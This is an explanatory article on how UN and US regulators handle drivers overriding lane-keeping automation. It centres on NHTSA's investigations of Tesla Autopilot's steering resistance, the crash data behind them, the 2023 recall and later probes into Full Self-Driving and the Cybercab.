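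For Level 2 cars, Regulation No. 171 defines assistance as something that does not limit the driver's ability to intervene at any time. The UN rules therefore let the car override the driver's steering mainly when the driver is allowed to stop watching. This fits the argument that authority should depend on who is better placed to know what is happening, but it fits less well when a driver has looked up before intervening and seen something the car has missed.

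In June 2026, regulators also adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems in cars, vans, buses and lorries. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185. Regulators also established parallel global rules under a separate agreement.

### Selling first, investigating later

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, rather than using the UN system of approval. None of those standards limits the force needed to override lane centring. If a design turns out to be dangerous, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate it as a defect and press for a recall.

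Under the UN regulations, an authority must judge a car's controllability from documents, tests and a limited number of drives, before anyone has driven it in ordinary traffic. NHTSA can examine what happened to real drivers, but only after some of them have crashed. Its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot is one of the few in which a regulator has published findings on how a car responded when drivers pushed on the wheel.

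### Autopilot and the driver's hands

Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) compares it with Level 2 systems from other carmakers. Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to steer, and if they persisted, Autosteer switched off. The other systems NHTSA tested paused lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically.

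NHTSA concluded that Tesla's design "can discourage drivers' involvement in the driving task". This is plausible, because if drivers had to overcome the motor and then switch the system back on for every small correction, they would soon learn to leave the wheel alone. But the investigators did not compare the attention of similar drivers using the two designs. Autopilot also differed from the other systems in its name, how easily drivers could switch it on, and how weakly it monitored them, so it's hard to tell how much the steering resistance mattered.

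The crashes show more clearly what can happen after the motor gives way. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. About half turned out to be irrelevant or lacked enough data. NHTSA sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
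- In 145, the car lost grip on a slippery road.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

In the last group of crashes, the problem of telling disagreement from a resting hand arose on real roads. The driver applied enough torque to cross the threshold, apparently without meaning to, and Autosteer stopped while the cruise control kept the car at speed. Investigators studied recordings and other data in detail for 55 of these crashes, and 43 of the 55 happened less than 5 seconds after the override. None of the 111 crashes was fatal.

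Drivers had so little time because even a slight angle can take a car out of its lane within seconds. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 108 km/h in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, and is pointing 1 degree to the right when the steering assistance stops. It drifts sideways at about half a metre per second and reaches the edge of the lane in 1.7 seconds. A driver who knows they have taken over can easily correct this, but one who thinks the car is still steering may not look up until the tyres reach the verge.

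The resistance that NHTSA criticised did not prevent these accidents. It may have made some of them harder to notice, because a driver used to a firm wheel could take a little extra resistance as normal. Pausing and resuming would probably have helped drivers who relaxed their arms soon enough for the motor to start steering again, but it would not have helped anyone whose arm kept pressing on the wheel.

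In the larger group of frontal crashes, drivers usually steered late or not at all. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them and for at least 10 seconds in 19. In 78% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not steer or began less than a second before impact.

These figures can't show how often Autopilot users crash compared with other drivers, or how often a driver's push on the wheel prevented a crash, since a correction that works leaves no crash report. NHTSA also warns that Tesla does not learn of every crash, because its cars mostly report those in which an airbag or similar device deploys. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record.

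### A recall that changed the warnings

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot. It agreed that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and promised an update to improve the warnings and make it clearer which functions were active. NHTSA's summary of the remedy mentions no change to how strongly the wheel resists the driver, or to what happens when the driver overcomes that resistance.

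NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports that 20 cars had crashed after receiving the update, in the same kinds of crash as before. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner turned it on, and the driver could easily turn it off. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), NHTSA could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update if the cabin camera was covered.

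Tesla had installed the new software on 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The figure doesn't measure whether drivers now pay more attention or are less likely to switch off the steering without noticing. The follow-up investigation appears to still be open.

### Findings and complaints since 2025

More recent investigations concern what Tesla now calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also a Level 2 system. In March 2026, NHTSA moved one of them to a more serious stage, according to the Associated Press article *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). That investigation covers nine crashes in fog, glare, dust or similar conditions, in which the cameras missed hazards and the software failed to alert the driver promptly. These look like silent failures that gave the driver nothing to resist.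 NHTSA could ask for a recall of 3.2 million cars. Tesla has told NHTSA that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the system breaks traffic laws, for instance by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. By December, it was looking into 62 complaints. Regulators say that many drivers in accidents reported no warning before the car behaved erratically (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). If the car did steer into the wrong lane, the driver had to override it. But drivers' accounts do not establish what the motor did or how hard the driver pushed.

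A fault in the car can also make the wheel hard to turn, without any disagreement between driver and automation. Owners of Tesla's 2023 Model 3 and Model Y complained of unexpectedly heavy steering or loss of steering control, which a driver might blame on lane assistance. Quartz (2026) reports that in the recall, the problem was traced to the power steering, where voltage irregularities and stress on circuit boards reduced the motor's assistance. Tesla issued a software fix for about 376,000 cars in early 2025, and NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026.

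None of these cases confirms that lane assistance overpowered a driver who was steering correctly. The best-supported finding is still from the Autopilot investigation, which found that Autopilot resisted drivers' steering and then stopped steering, sometimes without their knowledge. Crash reports usually record where the car went and whether the system was on. To show that the system overpowered a driver who was steering correctly, investigators would also need to know how much torque the driver and the motor each applied in the last few seconds before the crash.

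Some new cars have no steering wheel through which occupants could disagree with the automation. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few of its Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's self-certification of the cars, including how far it relied on treating some safety standards as not applicable to such a car, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).
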